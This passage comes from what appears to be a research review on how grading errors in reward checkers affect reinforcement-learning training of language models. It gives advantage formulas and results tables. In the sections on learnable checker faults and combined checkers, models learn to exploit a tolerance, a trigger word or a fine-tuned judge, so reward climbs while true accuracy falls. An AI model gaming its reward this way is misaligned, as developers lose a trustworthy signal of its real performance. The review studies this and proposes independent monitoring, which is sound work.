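4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

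Suppose a model answers the falling-ball question eight times and is right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If one of the correct answers is 17.5 km/h and the grader rejects it, its advantage becomes −0.38, the same as for the wrong answers, and training makes that answer less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

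### Why random errors weaken the signal

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Let a be the false-acceptance rate, b the false-rejection rate and p the share of the model's answers that are correct. The expected rewards are

correct answer: 1 − b

wrong answer: a

The formula for a reported score gives the group average as a + Jp, where J is Youden's J, or 1 − a − b. Subtracting this average leaves

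correct answer: (1 − b) − (a + Jp) = J(1 − p)

wrong answer: a − (a + Jp) = −Jp

A perfect grader would give 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the same factor. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the result slightly. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4 in the falling-ball example, J is 0.5 but the signal falls to 52% of its original size.

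When J is zero, correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward, so training favours neither. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average, and training makes them more common.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python programs. They used unit tests to check whether each program was correct, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

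| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and lost almost all its ability when J was slightly negative. Rad and colleagues argue that random errors only slow training when J is positive, so a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. However, their runs ended after two passes through the data, which was too early to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

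Longer training does not always help. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with this penalty, random grading errors also lower the final accuracy, because the reward signal is weaker while the penalty is unchanged. They also estimated the error rates of real graders and used them to correct the signal, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

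### How much random error a model can tolerate

The tolerable error rate depends partly on how the errors are distributed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming tasks and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of answers. With 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within one percentage point of training without errors, although the 95% interval includes a loss of almost three points. At 30% the loss was about two points, and from 40% performance dropped sharply.

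Grading errors on individual answers did more damage than errors on whole groups. Inverting the results for 10% of individual answers lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863, while inverting 10% of whole groups left it at 0.883. Inverting a group reverses every advantage in it, but the correctly graded groups are more numerous and outweigh the reversal. Individual errors change which answers in a group look best.

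The effect of grading errors also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by less than four points. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar contrast when correct answer keys were replaced with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still did well on new questions when nearly all the keys were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new questions.

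Qwen's gains in mathematics may be weak evidence of how good the grader is. In one reviewed study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Qwen's training data may have included the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen reproduced the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the gains.

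The evidence is seriously limited because 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results come from a single run.

### Errors that the model can learn to cause

Real grading errors often depend on features of the response, such as its format. A model can learn to avoid a format that the grader wrongly rejects, but it can also learn to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts.

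Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors in decimal addition and subtraction, where answers can be checked exactly. They trained two models with a correct checker and with versions that had specific faults added. Two of these versions accepted any response containing a chosen word, which tended to accompany sound working in one version and unsound working in the other. The table gives accuracy on new problems, measured with the correct checker.

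| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts a word linked to sound working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
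| Accepts a word linked to unsound working | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The faulty format rule did little lasting harm because the models learned to use another format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed Qwen, which switched to Chinese. The learnable false acceptances did much more harm. Results for the random errors were less consistent. At the same J, false rejections harmed OLMo more than false acceptances did, the reverse of what Rad and colleagues found.

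The 10% tolerance is the fault most likely to occur in technical grading. By about step 50, the models had learned to get within the tolerance, so the checker was accepting nearly all the wrong answers. Almost every response then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. A tolerance on only one side of the correct value accepts fewer wrong answers, but it did more damage, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A checker with a low error rate at the start of training can therefore still lead to poor training.

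A third model, already trained to follow instructions, was even more sensitive. Its accuracy stalled with a tolerance of 0.01%, which the cascade in Xin's audit also used, and eventually fell with every other tolerance tested. Sums like these produce many near misses, so the effect may be smaller in physics problems, where wrong methods often give very different values. But a tolerance that suits a benchmark may be too wide for training, and asking for more digits in the answer allows a narrower one.

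Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker at every tenth step repaired most of the damage in the runs that had stalled. In the runs that collapsed, they had to use it at every second step.

### Training with a combined checker

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested real graders in training. Its main runs started from Qwen2.5-7B and used DeepScaleR, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, with eight answers per question. Math-Verify provided the rewards, either alone or in a cascade with an LLM judge. Further runs repeated the comparison on Skywork-OR1, another mathematics set, and on general science questions.

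The mathematics scores below are averages over six benchmarks. The science scores are for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. Each score comes from the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) in its training run.

| Reward | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rules alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules and an untuned judge | 57.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
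| Rules and general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rules and a fine-tuned judge | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

On DeepScaleR, adding the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter judge to the rules improved the result by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Training for longer with the rules alone did not match this result. In general science, where the rules reject more than half of the correct answers, adding general-verifier produced a larger gain of 3.6 points.

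The experimenters then fine-tuned the untuned judge on examples of correct grading. Its precision and recall on a fixed set of answers rose, but it was a worse training reward. To find out why, they had GPT-4o regrade the model's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. At about step 450 on DeepScaleR, the reward jumped but GPT-4o's score did not, and towards the end GPT-4o's score fell steeply. The two scores also diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 in general science. Models in training can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, including ones that a test on ordinary answers does not reveal.

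Fine-tuning a judge does not always cause this problem. Runs with General-verifier, which is also fine-tuned, showed no such split. Neither did a run with xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. The reward in that run stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout. A verdict-only judge therefore looks promising, though the evidence is one run.

### Accuracy and usefulness as a reward

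Other studies found that a more accurate grader may improve training only slightly. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers, yet using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. The gain from the small judge in *TinyV* was also modest.

An inaccurate judge can still harm the model. In another reviewed experiment, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

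A judge with high recall can still be a poor training reward. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with two judges that predicted whether a program would pass, both with recall above 90%. With the larger judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With the smaller judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, even as the judge's rewards kept rising. The smaller judge had lower precision, but each judge was used in only one training run, so the experiment can't show whether lower precision caused the worse result.

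### Checks during training

An independent grader can catch this kind of failure if its verdicts are kept out of the reward. Regrading 1,000 answers at each checkpoint is enough to detect a fairly small gap between the two graders' average scores. If they disagree on 4% of answers, the 95% margin of error for that gap is about 1.2 percentage points. If the reward rises while the independent score stays flat or falls, that is a reason to stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint. People should also grade some of the answers, since two language models may make the same mistakes.

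Developers should remeasure the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates on the model's current answers, because rates from before training can go out of date quickly. In the arithmetic experiment, the false-acceptance rate approached 100% within about 50 steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the rates at the start and end of training, and the final checkpoint as well as the best one. On DeepScaleR, the best checkpoint from the fine-tuned judge's run scored slightly higher than rules alone, so reporting only that checkpoint would have hidden the later collapse.

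Strict rules are a safer starting point when false acceptance is the greater danger. They can slow learning and lower the final score by rejecting correct answers, but the model being trained can often learn to write answers in a form they accept. A developer who adds an LLM judge to recover the wrongly rejected answers should keep checking what the judge accepts as the trained model changes.
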